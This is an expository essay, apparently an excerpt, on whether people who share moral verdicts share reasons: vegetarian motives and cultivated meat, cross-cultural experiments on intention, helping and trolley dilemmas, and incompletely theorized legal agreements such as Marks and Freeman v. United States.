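Vegetarians who object to an animal's death and those who object to eating flesh will agree about an ordinary steak, which involves both, and a dish of lentils, which involves neither. The two reasons lead to different judgments about three other foods.

| Food | If the reason is harm to animals | If the reason is pollution by flesh |
|---|---|---|
| Meat grown from cells, without slaughter | acceptable | avoid |
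| Vegetables from a kitchen that also cooks meat | acceptable | avoid |
| Milk from a dairy that treats its cows badly | avoid | acceptable |

These predictions apply to people who have only one reason to avoid meat. They also assume that flesh pollutes however it was produced. Someone who thinks meat pollutes because of the violence of slaughter could accept meat grown from cells. The four statements Ruby and colleagues used mix the two ideas, since one is that killing and eating animals makes people more aggressive.

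### Meat grown without slaughter

Producers make cultivated meat by growing an animal's muscle cells outside its body. If Western vegetarians cared only about harm, most of them should not object to eating it. In *Would you eat a burger made in a petri dish?*, Rosenfeld and Tomiyama (2022) asked 398 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, about cultivated meat and found that 55% of the vegetarians thought it too disgusting to try, compared with 35% of the meat-eaters.

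In a second study, with 590 people, they looked at what was associated with the disgust. Both vegetarians and meat-eaters were more disgusted by cultivated meat the more unnatural it seemed to them. Vegetarians who felt that they would be eating part of an animal were more disgusted, while meat-eaters who felt this were less disgusted. So many of these vegetarians seem to find flesh repulsive even when no animal has died for it.

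But this finding is about appetite. A vegetarian can think that eating cultivated meat is permissible and still not want to eat it, and Rosenfeld and Tomiyama cite earlier research in which vegetarians were more likely than meat-eaters to see its benefits. The disgust may also have grown out of the moral objection. Ruby and colleagues cite work by Paul Rozin and others, which found that Western vegetarians who start out from concern for animals later adopt more additional reasons than those who start out from concern for their health. So the 55% figure is evidence against the idea that concern about harm alone determines what Western vegetarians will eat, but it is little evidence of what they think is wrong.

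Purity can also shape Western opinion about cultivated meat. The University of Edinburgh's *Morals are key to views on lab-grown meat* describes a survey of more than 1,800 adults in the United States and Germany. People who cared more about purity as a moral value thought worse of cultivated meat, but how much they cared about harm was not consistently linked to their opinion. The survey did not specifically recruit vegetarians, and purity here had more to do with living naturally than with religious pollution.

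Bryant, Szejda and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Consumer Perceptions of Plant-Based and Clean Meat*, asked the same questions in the United States, India and China. In both the United States and India, people who avoided meat were less likely than omnivores to say they would buy cultivated meat. This contradicts the simple prediction that Western vegetarians would welcome it and Indian vegetarians would refuse it. The link between diet and reluctance was stronger in India (a standardised coefficient of −0.141, against −0.066 in the United States), but the two figures are hard to compare because the researchers adjusted for different variables in each country and because a standardised coefficient also depends on how many vegetarians are in the sample.

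Their other results also go against the expected contrast. Seeing cultivated meat as ethical predicted an intention to buy it in India but not in the United States, and finding it disgusting predicted reluctance in the United States but not in India. However, most of the participants ate meat, and the Indians were disproportionately urban, rich and educated. The researchers also removed any factor that was not statistically significant from each country's model, so a factor missing from a model may still have an effect.

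Disgust did predict attitudes to cultivated meat in a later Indian survey of 255 English-speaking adults, reported in the preprint *Perceived Behavioural Control and Animal-Welfare Ethics Predict Cultured Meat Acceptance in India* (2026). Concern for animal welfare was the strongest predictor of a favourable attitude (β = 0.487), while greater disgust predicted a less favourable one (β = −0.272). The first figure means that people one standard deviation higher in concern had an attitude about half a standard deviation more favourable, with disgust, perceived unnaturalness and health worries held constant.

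This finding counts against the view that Indians care about the purity of food and Westerners care about animals. It counts less against what Ruby and colleagues found, because only 17 of the 255 respondents were vegetarians and 4 were vegans. The survey is mainly about Indians who eat meat, and Indian meat-eaters in the 2013 study also reported a fair amount of concern for animals. The survey found no significant difference between dietary groups, but with so few vegetarians, that means little. By a rough calculation, vegetarians would have had to differ from omnivores by about 0.7 standard deviations for the survey to have a good chance of detecting it. The questionnaire also didn't measure belief in ahimsa or concern about purity, so it cannot show whether either matters more than animal welfare. Because the survey covered only one country, it cannot test whether Indians and Westerners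 differ.

### Kitchens that also cook meat

Cooking a vegetable curry in a kitchen where someone also fried chicken harms no more animals, so a vegetarian who cares only about harm could eat it, but one who thinks that meat pollutes whatever it touches could not. Pew interviewed nearly 30,000 Indian adults face to face in 17 languages in 2019 and 2020, as Quartz reports. Interviewers asked vegetarians whether they would ever eat in places where people also eat meat.

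| Vegetarians who would eat ... | Hindus | Hindus in the South | Jains |
|---|---|---|---|
| in a restaurant that also serves meat | 36% | 64% | 8% |
| at the home of a non-vegetarian friend or neighbour | 39% | 67% | 11% |

The figures for Hindus as a whole are consistent with many of them worrying about pollution. The figures for Jains are more surprising. Jains have the strictest principle of non-harming, so if they avoided meat only to prevent harm, we would expect them to accept shared kitchens, but hardly any of them would use one. They may be concerned about pollution as well as harm. Or non-harming may itself give them reason to stay away, because a restaurant that serves meat pays for slaughter and its cooks may put onions in the vegetables. Willingness to use a shared kitchen is therefore a less clear test of whether people are concerned about harm or pollution than it first appears.

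Habit and necessity probably matter too. In the South, only 30% of Hindus are vegetarians, so those who refused to eat with non-vegetarians would have few places to eat. Christianity has no general rule against meat, and 77% of Christian vegetarians would eat at a non-vegetarian's home.

Pew did not put these questions to Western vegetarians, so there is no comparable figure for them, but they may also mind contact with meat. In an experiment described by BBC Science Focus, vegetarians who looked at cooked chicken, bacon and steak reported nausea and said they would dislike anything that had touched the meat. They also objected to meat on ideological grounds. A vegetarian can therefore refuse to eat from a shared pan out of ordinary disgust, without believing in spiritual pollution.

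### Milk from industrial dairies

An Indian vegetarian who worries about purity should be more permissive about some milk than a vegetarian who worries about harm to animals. Suppose a large dairy takes calves from their mothers soon after birth and sells the cows for slaughter when their milk runs out. Concern about harm to animals is a reason to refuse the milk, but concern only about pollution by flesh is not.

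The closest evidence is about attachment to dairy. Faunalytics surveyed 801 Indians aged 18 to 28 who lived with their parents, and 54% said the place of dairy in their cultural identity was an obstacle to eating only plants. The report uses "cultural identity" to mean food traditions, family rituals and national heritage, but not religious belief. This finding is consistent with a diet that was never based mainly on concern about harm to animals, but other explanations fit equally well. According to Faunalytics, most Indian adults don't know about standard practices in animal farming, and people can't object to how dairy cows are treated if they don't know about it. The survey also asked about obstacles to changing diet, and someone can find milk hard to give up even if they believe the cows are treated wrongly.

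Most Western vegetarians who aren't vegans also eat dairy products. If they avoided meat only because it harms animals, and they knew how the milk was produced, they would presumably give up dairy too. They may object to killing animals for food but not to harming them in other ways, or they may not connect a glass of milk with the slaughter of the cow. A good test would give vegetarians in both countries the same description of a dairy, vary how it treats its cows, and ask whether buying the milk is wrong.

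### Wrong for everyone?

Two vegetarians may both call eating meat wrong, although one means that nobody should do it and the other means only that her own people should not. If the reason is the animal's suffering, it hardly matters who eats the meat. A duty to one's family or religion binds only members of that group. The belief that meat pollutes the person who eats it could support either view, since someone might think it degrades everyone or only those who are supposed to keep themselves pure.

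In a Pew survey of Hindus, including those who eat meat, almost three-quarters said that a person who eats beef cannot be Hindu. The question was about who counts as a Hindu, so the answers don't show whether respondents see avoiding beef as a rule only for Hindus or think that Muslims and Christians also do wrong when they eat it. Other evidence suggests that some Hindus apply the standard more widely. Some upper-caste Hindus call the diets of other communities immoral, and laws against slaughtering cows restrict Indians of every religion.

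In the first study by Ruby and colleagues, American vegetarians put more weight than omnivores on universal values such as peace and equality. This shows how widely their concern extends, but not whether they condemn other people for eating meat. A more direct test would be to ask vegetarians in both countries the question that Haidt and colleagues asked about foreign customs, in this case whether the custom of a distant country where nearly everyone eats meat is wrong or merely different.

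## What do cross-cultural experiments find when the case is changed?

Some psychologists and anthropologists have changed one feature of an act, such as whether the person meant to do it, and compared the verdicts of people in several societies. This tests which features the verdicts depend on. Ruby and colleagues could not test this because they did not vary the food they asked vegetarians about, and neither could Haidt and his colleagues, who never altered their stories.

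If people agree about the original act but disagree about the altered one, they may have had different reasons for agreeing, or they may have understood the new story differently. If they still agree, they may share a reason, or the researchers may have changed a detail that didn't matter to any of them.

### Deliberate wrongs and accidents

Suppose a man in a crowded market walks off with a stranger's bag. One onlooker condemns him because the owner has lost the bag, and another because he meant to steal it. If he had instead mistaken the bag for his own, only the first onlooker would still have a reason to condemn him.

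In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues told stories like this to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies that live by hunting, herding or small farming, among them the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a town in western Ukraine.

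The stories covered four wrongs: stealing a bag, striking someone, poisoning a village well and breaking a food taboo. In one version the person acted deliberately and in another by accident. Two further versions did not state his intention but gave him a motive for or against the act, such as seeing that the bag held expensive things or nothing of value. Each participant heard four stories and rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him. The motive made about as much difference as the intention, so the researchers analysed the two together.

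Across the ten societies, an intention or motive multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about five. If half of the participants would condemn an accident, about 83% would condemn the same act done on purpose. The odds rose by a factor of 20 for theft (from 50% to 95% in the same example) and 7 for poisoning (to 88%). For the food taboo they rose by a factor of only 1.5 (to 60%), an increase that chance could explain, but only barely.

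The effect of intention varied widely between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, while in Yasawa and among the Himba there was no significant effect overall. The Hadza also gave intention little or no weight for theft and poisoning. The societies differed most over theft and hardly at all over the food taboo, where intention mattered little anywhere. Earlier Western research might have suggested that they would differ most over the taboo, because it had found that intention matters least for purity rules.

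Each society had only about 32 participants, so comparisons within a single society rest on few people. If the researchers spread the stories evenly, about 16 people in Yasawa judged a poisoning with intent or a motive, and another 16 judged one with neither. A modest effect of intention could easily go unnoticed in a sample that small.

Barrett and colleagues also told participants stories about a man who strikes someone, and varied why he did it. He might be defending himself, or need to reach a bucket to put out a fire. He might have a history of mental illness, or think that he was breaking up a fight when the two men were only playing. In the last story, he believed that hitting weak people is good because it toughens them, though his community disagreed.

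In all ten societies, people judged the man much less harshly if he acted in self-defence or to put out the fire. His unusual moral belief did not excuse him in any of them. Insanity and the mistake about the fight were strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but no excuse in Yasawa.

The Yasawan answers fit a reason based on what happened, not on what the man thought. Any onlooker can see the danger from a man with a knife or a burning building, but in the story of the playful fight, the man only believed there was danger. The mistaken rescue is therefore a better separating case than the other excuses, because it distinguishes real danger from a belief in it. People in Yasawa and Los Angeles agreed that real danger excuses a blow, but disagreed about whether a sincere mistake does.

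### Different reasons or different readings?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thought the study showed very little. In his blog post *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), he doubted that notions such as "bad person", "on purpose" and "punishment" are similar enough across cultures for researchers to compare the ratings as numbers. He also pointed out that the Yasawans had given almost the same mild rating to every act, deliberate or not. They may have thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer.

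He also thought that the stolen bag was a poor story to use in Yasawa. The thief and the owner are strangers, but nearly everyone on the island knows everyone else. Other research there had found that villagers consider it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from people they know. If they pictured the owner as a rich outsider, they may never have agreed with people in Los Angeles about the deliberate theft. In that case, their judgments of the accidental theft would not be evidence that an agreement had broken down.

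Two findings count against the idea that the Yasawans were only pointing to the middle. They gave different ratings when the man had struck someone in self-defence or to reach the bucket. And in a 2019 experiment by McNamara and colleagues, indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harms more harshly than Fijians of Indian descent or North Americans did. When the experiment directed some participants' attention to what the character was thinking, the Yasawans' judgments changed more than the other groups' did. So they can take intention into account, but may not do so unless something draws their attention to it.

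H. Clark Barrett, the study's lead author, replied to Sperber that differences in how people understood the stories might account for "some, much, or all" of the variation. He defended the design as a trade-off, because a team testing many stories in many places cannot also study each local pattern in depth. Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked how the researchers could then be confident that moral judgments themselves varied. The objection is fair, because the researchers asked participants how intentional each act was and how it affected the victim. From the answers, they could identify someone who missed that the theft was an accident, but not someone who thought a careful man would have looked inside the bag.

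Carelessness is central to *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, a later paper by Barrett and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe (2021). They argue that no known society simply ignores what people think and intend. They suggest that societies may agree that reasonable mistakes are excusable but disagree about which mistakes are reasonable. For example, people who depend on scarce water may feel that nobody should put any substance into a shared well. They would then condemn a man who poured in insecticide believing it was safe, because he should not have taken the risk.

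On this account, the groups share a principle but stop agreeing because they have different beliefs about danger and care. Duncker made the same point about moneylending. Researchers could test this account by varying how careful the man was. If he had asked two experienced neighbours whether the powder was safe, people who condemn carelessness should become more lenient, while people who care only about the poisoned water should not.

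People may also doubt what they are told someone was thinking. In parts of the Pacific, including the region around Yasawa, anthropologists have described norms against guessing what others think. Among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, people in legal disputes argue that only God knows why someone committed an offence. The anthropologist Alan Rumsey takes this as a warning that people lie about their intentions, not as a sign that intentions are unimportant. A participant who thinks this way might read that the man took the bag by mistake and suspect that this is just an excuse.

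Whether people judge an effect to be intentional can also depend on who is acting. In *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) told people about a leader who adopts a plan to raise profits. He knows the plan will also affect the environment and says he doesn't care. In one version the plan harms the environment, and in the other it helps. Americans usually say that the leader harmed the environment intentionally but did not help it intentionally. In Samoa the pattern reversed, and people were more likely to say that he helped intentionally than that he harmed intentionally. People in Vanuatu tended the same way, but less strongly.

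Follow-up experiments suggested that the reversal had to do with the leader's status. The leader in the story was a chief executive in most places but a village high chief in Samoa, Vanuatu and Costa Rica. The Costa Rican answers still leaned the same way as the American ones, though only 21 people took part there. If Samoans and Americans disagree about whether to blame such a leader, they may disagree about what he intended rather than about whether intention matters.

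Barrett and Saxe also argue that the role of intention varies more within societies than between them. The best evidence is that the same people treat intention differently for different wrongs. In Madagascar, many people believe that incest brings failed crops and dead children, whether or not the couple knew they were related. The whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same adults distinguish accidents from deliberate acts when someone breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills their chicken. An accident calls for an apology and compensation, while a deliberate act leads to a village assembly and punitive damages. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, conclude that people there understand the role of intention even in cases of incest, but are also considering a separate and more troubling question about what incest means for society.

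Americans similarly tend to ignore intention when judging someone who broke a speed limit or had sex with a person below the age of consent. They also think that accident victims should be compensated even if nobody meant any harm. Curtin and colleagues searched historical records and found that 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information had some rule imposing the same punishment or payment for accidental and deliberate harm, usually for a killing. Two societies could both demand payment after an accidental death even if only one thinks the killer did wrong.

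Barrett and Saxe overstate how much the statistics from the ten societies support their argument. They point out that the interaction between society and type of wrong was about twice as large as the interaction between society and intention. But the larger figure measures how seriously each society takes each wrong, such as whether it considers theft worse than violence, regardless of intention. The relevant comparison is between how much the effect of intention varied across societies and how much it varied across wrongs, which was almost the same (0.26 and 0.25).

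The experiment shows that people in these societies gave different verdicts on accidents and mistakes, but not why. Different reasons are a plausible explanation, especially in Yasawa, where a second experiment had a similar result. In the poisoned well case, it seems at least as likely that people disagreed about what counts as careful behaviour.

### The duty to help

Miller, Bersoff and Harwood (1990), in *Perceptions of social responsibilities in India and in the United States*, asked 400 Indian and American adults and children about stories in which someone fails to help a person in need. The need was life-threatening, moderately serious or minor. When a life was at stake, participants in both countries tended to see the failure to help as a moral matter. When the need was minor, the Indians still tended to see it that way, but the Americans tended to see helping as a personal decision.

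The agreement about life-threatening need therefore did not extend to minor need. This could happen even if both groups have the same reason. Perhaps both think that the duty to help comes from how badly someone needs help, and the Indians require less need before they see a duty. Or perhaps the Indians think that the duty comes from the relationship between the two people, so the degree of need hardly matters. Both explanations predict that Indians will see a duty at all three levels. To distinguish them, researchers would have to test whether Indians still see a duty when the need is trivial, and whether they stop seeing one when the relationship is different.

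In a later study (1998), Miller and Bersoff varied how much the person liked whoever needed help. This made no difference to the Indians' views of the duty to help in any of the cases, or to the Americans' views of what parents owe. Both groups seem to think that parents' duty to help does not depend on affection.

An earlier study, from 1992, used cases in which an obligation of justice conflicted with an obligation to a particular person. Most Indian participants put the personal obligation first, and most American participants put justice first. These cases come close to separating people who agree for different reasons, but they show only which obligation people rank higher. An Indian participant who puts a friend before justice may still care about justice when no friend is involved.

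### Killing one person to save five

In everyday life, refusing to kill anyone rarely means letting more people die, but in a trolley dilemma it does. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and someone can save them by diverting it to a side track, where it will kill one. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) cites figures of 81% in the United States, 63% in Russia and 52% in China for the share of people who think this is permissible. People also disagree within each country, and in China they are almost evenly divided.

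One study asked 327 Russians and 332 people from the United States, Britain and Canada to judge 30 stories in which one person dies and five survive. The stories came in pairs that differed in a single feature. People in both samples thought it was worse to cause the death by acting than by failing to act, and worse to cause it as a means of saving the others than as a side effect. They also thought it was worse if the killer touched the victim.

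Despite this, Russian men were less willing than Western men to accept the sacrifice of one person for five, though there was no such difference among women. Age does not explain the gap, because older participants in both samples were less willing to accept the sacrifice, and the Russians were about ten years younger on average. These people seem to have the same operative reasons and still give different verdicts, which is the reverse of Ana and Tom. Two groups can both object more strongly to a killing when it involves touching the victim, but if one group was already close to forbidding the act, touching may change only that group's verdict.

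One of the three distinctions was not found in every population. Arutyunova and colleagues describe a study in which rural Maya, like Westerners, thought that using a death as a means was worse than causing it as a side effect. But they judged harm caused by acting to be about as bad as harm caused by failing to act. Better-educated urban Maya responded more like the Western participants.

A much larger study, *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022), had 27,502 participants in 45 countries, grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. It varied whether the killer has to use physical force, as when he pushes a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Participants rated how acceptable the killing was on a scale from 1 to 9, both in the trolley dilemma and in a similar one about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea.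 The table shows how many points lower the average rating was when the killing required physical force.

| Dilemma | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Speedboat | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

In both dilemmas, people in every cluster judged the killing less acceptable when it involved physical force. The researchers had also predicted that physical force and using a death as a means would matter more in collectivist countries, where people put more weight on the group. They found no strong association between collectivism and the judgments.

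They then tested whether physical force matters more when the death is a means of saving the five than when it is a side effect. They measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data would be if the effect existed than if it did not, and counted a factor above 10 as strong. The factor was about 150 billion in the Western cluster, but the results were inconclusive in the Southern cluster, at 9.4, and the Eastern cluster, at 0.6. The trolley version of this test had 2,971 Western participants and only 323 Eastern ones, so the study may have missed an effect in the East.

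Bago and colleagues excluded 80.6% of participants from their main analysis, mostly participants who already knew such dilemmas or had failed an attention check. When the researchers included those who knew the dilemmas, the effect of physical force remained, and the evidence that physical force matters more when the death is a means also became strong in the Southern cluster.

*Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrificing one person for five among people who live by small-scale farming in Nicaragua. The Russian and Chinese figures therefore don't show that people outside the West are generally less willing to make such sacrifices.

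### Everyday wrongs in Tehran, Seoul and Los Angeles

Some researchers have used everyday situations instead of trolley problems, which few people will ever face. In *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* (2021), Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues asked 25 university-educated adults in Tehran, mostly hospital staff, to rate short stories about conduct such as lying, stealing and lending money to a struggling friend. The participants rated each story on 13 scales, including how morally appropriate the act was, how much it harmed others, and whether it was illegal or broke a social norm. The researchers then compared these ratings with earlier American ratings of the same stories.

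In both countries, acts that people rated as morally inappropriate also tended to get high ratings for breaking norms, being illegal and harming others. The similarity in the paper's title refers to this pattern, not to whether Iranians and Americans gave the same verdicts. If the Iranians had rated every act two points more harshly than the Americans, the analysis would have given the same result.

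The study also cannot show whether Iranians and Americans share a reason for their judgments. Harm, illegality and the breach of a norm tended to occur in the same stories, so only a few stories could help separate their effects. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest that religious belief may partly explain why their participants objected to harming others, but they had no rating for whether an act broke a religious rule.

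Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) measured verdicts directly in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm in Seoul and Los Angeles*. They interviewed 52 people on the streets of Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles about six wrongs, including a man cheating a stranger at a market and another beating his wife without provocation. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good), the average rating was 2.01 in Seoul and 1.98 in Los Angeles.

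Participants in Seoul attributed these acts to the situation much more than participants in Los Angeles did. On a scale from 1 (the act was due to the kind of person the man was) to 9 (it was due to the situation), the average was 7.06 in Seoul and 3.40 in Los Angeles. People in Seoul were also much more likely to think that almost anyone in the same situation would have done the same. Yet within each city, these explanations were almost unrelated to how wrong people thought the acts were.

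This is clear evidence that people can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about what caused the act, but the cause of an act is not a reason for calling it wrong. Someone in Seoul might think that poverty drives people to theft, and someone in Los Angeles that thieves are greedy, while both condemn theft because it harms the owner. Disagreement about causes should matter more when the situation might excuse the person, but the researchers had chosen wrongs with few excuses. The story that came closest to offering an excuse was about a man who hits a friend for accidentally injuring him. It was the only one of the six stories on which the verdicts differed significantly, and participants in Seoul were more lenient. But one such result out of six could be due to chance.

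Holbrook and colleagues then asked how bad each act would be if it had happened long ago or in a distant society, or if local leaders had said it was not bad. Each of these changes led people in both cities to judge the acts less harshly. People in Seoul softened their judgments more when the act was far away, with an average rating of 2.61 against 2.23 in Los Angeles, and the gap was similar for acts in the distant past. But these differences are small on a nine-point scale, and people in both cities still considered the acts bad.

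An earlier study by Daniel Fessler and colleagues, *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, used nearly the same stories in places including Yasawa and Storozhnitsa. People in all seven societies judged wrongs less harshly when they happened far away or long ago, but the approval of local leaders had a significant effect in only four. Distance in space or time therefore seems to affect moral judgments in many societies, although few people would probably mention it when asked why stealing is wrong.

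### Which agreements lasted?

The table lists the clearest results. For the dilemmas about killing, "agreement" means only that a change moved the verdicts in the same direction, since people did not always agree on whether the killing was permissible.

| Study | Change to the case | Did agreement last? |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | A blow becomes self-defence | Yes, in all ten societies it became less wrong |
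| Barrett and colleagues | A theft becomes a mistake | No, this mattered greatly in some societies and hardly at all in others |
| Miller and colleagues | Life-threatening need becomes minor | No, Indians still tended to see a moral duty and Americans did not |
| Bago and colleagues | A killing requires physical force | Yes, it became less acceptable in all three clusters |
| Arutyunova and colleagues | A death becomes a means and not a side effect | Yes, it became less acceptable in both samples |
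| Holbrook and colleagues | A wrong happens far away | Mostly, though Seoul softened more than Los Angeles |

All of these experiments grouped people by where they lived, not by their reasons. This makes it hard to say that different reasons caused the disagreements, especially since people within one society often have different reasons too. Holbrook and colleagues did ask participants to justify their verdicts, but most answers were of the form "because it is stealing", and the researchers did not analyse them.

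A better experiment would first find out people's reasons. Researchers could ask people in several societies to judge a deliberate theft, and then ask whether it would still be wrong if the owner had lost nothing, or if the thief had meant no harm. They could use the answers to predict each person's verdict on a different kind of case, such as the poisoned well, after checking how careful that person thought the man had been. If the predictions were accurate, and people with the same reason agreed about the well wherever they lived, that would be good evidence that the reasons explain the disagreement. If people instead agreed with their neighbours whatever their reasons, the disagreement would more likely come from something neighbours share, such as a belief about how dangerous it is to put anything in a well.

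## What happens when judges or nations agree and leave their reasons open?

Unlike the people in these experiments, who answered separately, judges who hear a case together must reach a joint verdict, which later courts must then apply to new cases. If the judges agreed on who should win but not on why, a later court may be unable to tell what their decision requires. Governments that adopt a declaration of rights can leave its interpreters with the same problem.

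In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. Sometimes people agree on an abstract principle but not on what follows from it. For example, nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Sometimes they agree on an outcome but not on the theory behind it. People who want the law to protect endangered species may believe that humans have duties to nature, that ecosystems need the species to stay stable, or that an obscure species might one day provide a medicine. Sunstein also describes a mixture of the two, as when people accept a ban on racial discrimination but disagree about why equality matters and whether the ban rules out affirmative action.

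He is mostly interested in agreement on outcomes. The judges he has in mind share only a modest reason. They might agree that an employer cannot fire someone for refusing to commit perjury, because employers must not require workers to commit crimes. They don't need a common theory of what employers and workers owe each other.

One of his examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence of how much crime small differences in punishment prevent. The commission gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past. Stephen Breyer, a member who later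 joined the Supreme Court, explained that they couldn't do anything more rational, because there were good arguments "pointing in opposite directions".

### Why judges might leave theories out

Judges have many cases and little time, and they often disagree with their colleagues about fundamental questions. If they had to settle those questions first, they would decide very little. Sunstein also thinks a narrow ruling is kinder to the people who lose. A judge can vote to keep a constitutional right to abortion out of respect for precedent, without telling its opponents they are wrong to see the fetus as a human being. They lose the case, but the court has not rejected their deepest beliefs, which may still help them win another.

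He also has an argument that doesn't depend on disagreement. A theory that explains all of free speech by its value to democracy, say, will probably give the wrong answer somewhere, because speech matters for other reasons too. Judges who work from particular cases are more likely to notice those reasons and can change their minds more easily. American courts came to see sex discrimination as similar to race discrimination, which a complete theory of equality adopted too early might have prevented.

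People can agree on an outcome that is wrong. Sunstein admits that the Sentencing Commission's averages may reflect the ignorance and prejudice of earlier judges.

### How a later court extends a ruling

Judges usually extend old decisions by analogy. They look for the features a new case shares with an old one, work out a low-level principle that explains the old verdict, and ask whether it covers the new case. But more than one principle may explain the old verdict, just as several rules fitted everything the villagers had said about goats.

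Sunstein discusses a federal law that imposed a long prison sentence on anyone who used a gun in connection with a drug sale. The obvious target is a dealer who carries a gun as a weapon. One could object to his carrying it because he might shoot somebody, or because he brings guns into the drug trade. Then a man named Smith traded his gun for cocaine. He threatened nobody, but he did bring a gun into the drug trade.

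The Supreme Court held that Smith had used the gun in the sense the law meant, partly because bartering with it created the same dangers as carrying it. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented because he thought that Congress had meant using a gun as a weapon, and that judges should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. As Sunstein points out, neither side needed a grand theory of punishment to make its case. But they disagreed over which of two reasons to follow, and those reasons had never conflicted in the obvious cases.

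Bathaee (2007) objects in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when a court leaves out its theory, a later court has to supply one. This is less of a problem when judges must follow precedent closely. But the Supreme Court can depart from its own earlier readings of the Constitution, so a later majority has much freedom to supply a theory the earlier judges would have rejected. Bathaee concludes that courts should define more precisely what they have decided.

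Sunstein accepts part of this. He says that judges may feel pushed towards general theories because low-level reasoning gives a poor account of which similarities matter, but that they should go only as far as the case requires. Waiting has an advantage, because a judge facing a case where the reasons lead to different results knows its facts, which earlier judges could only have guessed. But anyone who has to act before that case arises, such as a defendant deciding whether to accept a plea bargain, can't know which reason the court will adopt.

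### The narrowest grounds

Sometimes judges agree on who wins but don't share even a modest reason for it. The U.S. Supreme Court has nine justices, and usually at least five of them sign one opinion, whose reasoning lower courts follow. If five justices agree on the result but write separate opinions, lower courts have to work out what, if anything, the Court has decided beyond that one case.

In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court told lower courts that when a majority of justices had agreed on a result but not on the reasons, the courts should follow the justices who had supported the result "on the narrowest grounds". The Court was interpreting *Memoirs*, an earlier case in which it had protected a book against a charge of obscenity. Three justices had set a strict standard that the government had to meet before it could ban a book. Justices Black and Douglas had voted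 with them on broader grounds, because they thought the Constitution protected even obscene books.

The rule works well here. Black and Douglas would protect every book the other three would, and others too. A lower court that protected a book under the three justices' standard could therefore be confident that at least five justices would agree.

The rule is harder to apply when one reason isn't just a more cautious version of the other. Williams notes in *Questioning Marks* that the Court has given lower courts little direct guidance beyond that single sentence. In *United States v. Davis* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said that courts have read the rule in two main ways. Some ask whether one opinion's reasoning is contained in the other's. Others look for a rule whose results a majority of the justices would have accepted, whatever their reasoning.

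### Freeman's plea bargain

The difficulty became obvious after *Freeman v. United States* (2011), which concerned the Sentencing Commission's guidelines. These give a range of months in prison for each offence and criminal record, and a judge must consider that range before sentencing. If the commission later lowers the range, a prisoner may ask for a shorter sentence only when the original sentence was "based on" the old range.

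Freeman had pleaded guilty under an agreement with the prosecutors that recommended a particular sentence. A judge can reject this kind of agreement but, after accepting it, must impose the recommended sentence. So the justices had to decide whether Freeman's sentence was based on the sentencing range or on the agreement.

Four justices said that such sentences are usually based on the range, because the judge has to compare the proposed sentence with the range before accepting the deal. Their opinion is called the plurality, the opinion with the most support on the winning side when none has a majority. Four dissenters said that the sentence is always based on the agreement. Justice Sonia Sotomayor said that it is usually based on the agreement, but is based on the range if the agreement uses the range to set the sentence. Freeman's agreement did, so she voted for him and he won five to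 four.

The plurality looked at what the judge relied on, while Sotomayor looked at what the agreement said. Freeman's case met both tests. The table shows who would be eligible to ask for a shorter sentence in other cases if each justice kept the view they took in Freeman's.

| Kind of case | Plurality (4 justices) | Sotomayor | Dissent (4 justices) | Votes for the prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
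| Agreement uses the range and the judge relies on it | eligible | eligible | not eligible | 5 |
| Agreement doesn't use the range but the judge relies on it | eligible | not eligible | not eligible | 4 |
| Agreement uses the range but the judge doesn't rely on it | not eligible | eligible | not eligible | 1 |
| Agreement doesn't use the range and the judge doesn't rely on it | not eligible | not eligible | not eligible | 0 |

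Nine federal appeals courts decided that Sotomayor's opinion was the narrowest and followed it. SCOTUSblog's case summary, *Freeman v. United States* (2011), also calls her opinion "controlling". The Ninth Circuit at first agreed, but in *Davis* it joined the appeals court for the District of Columbia, which had held that no opinion in *Freeman* was binding. Both courts then adopted the plurality's view because they found it more persuasive.

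The two sides disagreed about the third kind of case in the table. In a 2011 opinion published by FindLaw, the Fourth Circuit appeals court reasoned that every justice in the plurality would agree with Sotomayor whenever an agreement expressly uses the range. If so, her opinion is contained in theirs, as in *Memoirs*. Following her opinion would then always give the verdict that most of the nine justices would have given, because the four in the plurality would side with her whenever she favoured the prisoner, and the four dissenters would whenever she didn't.

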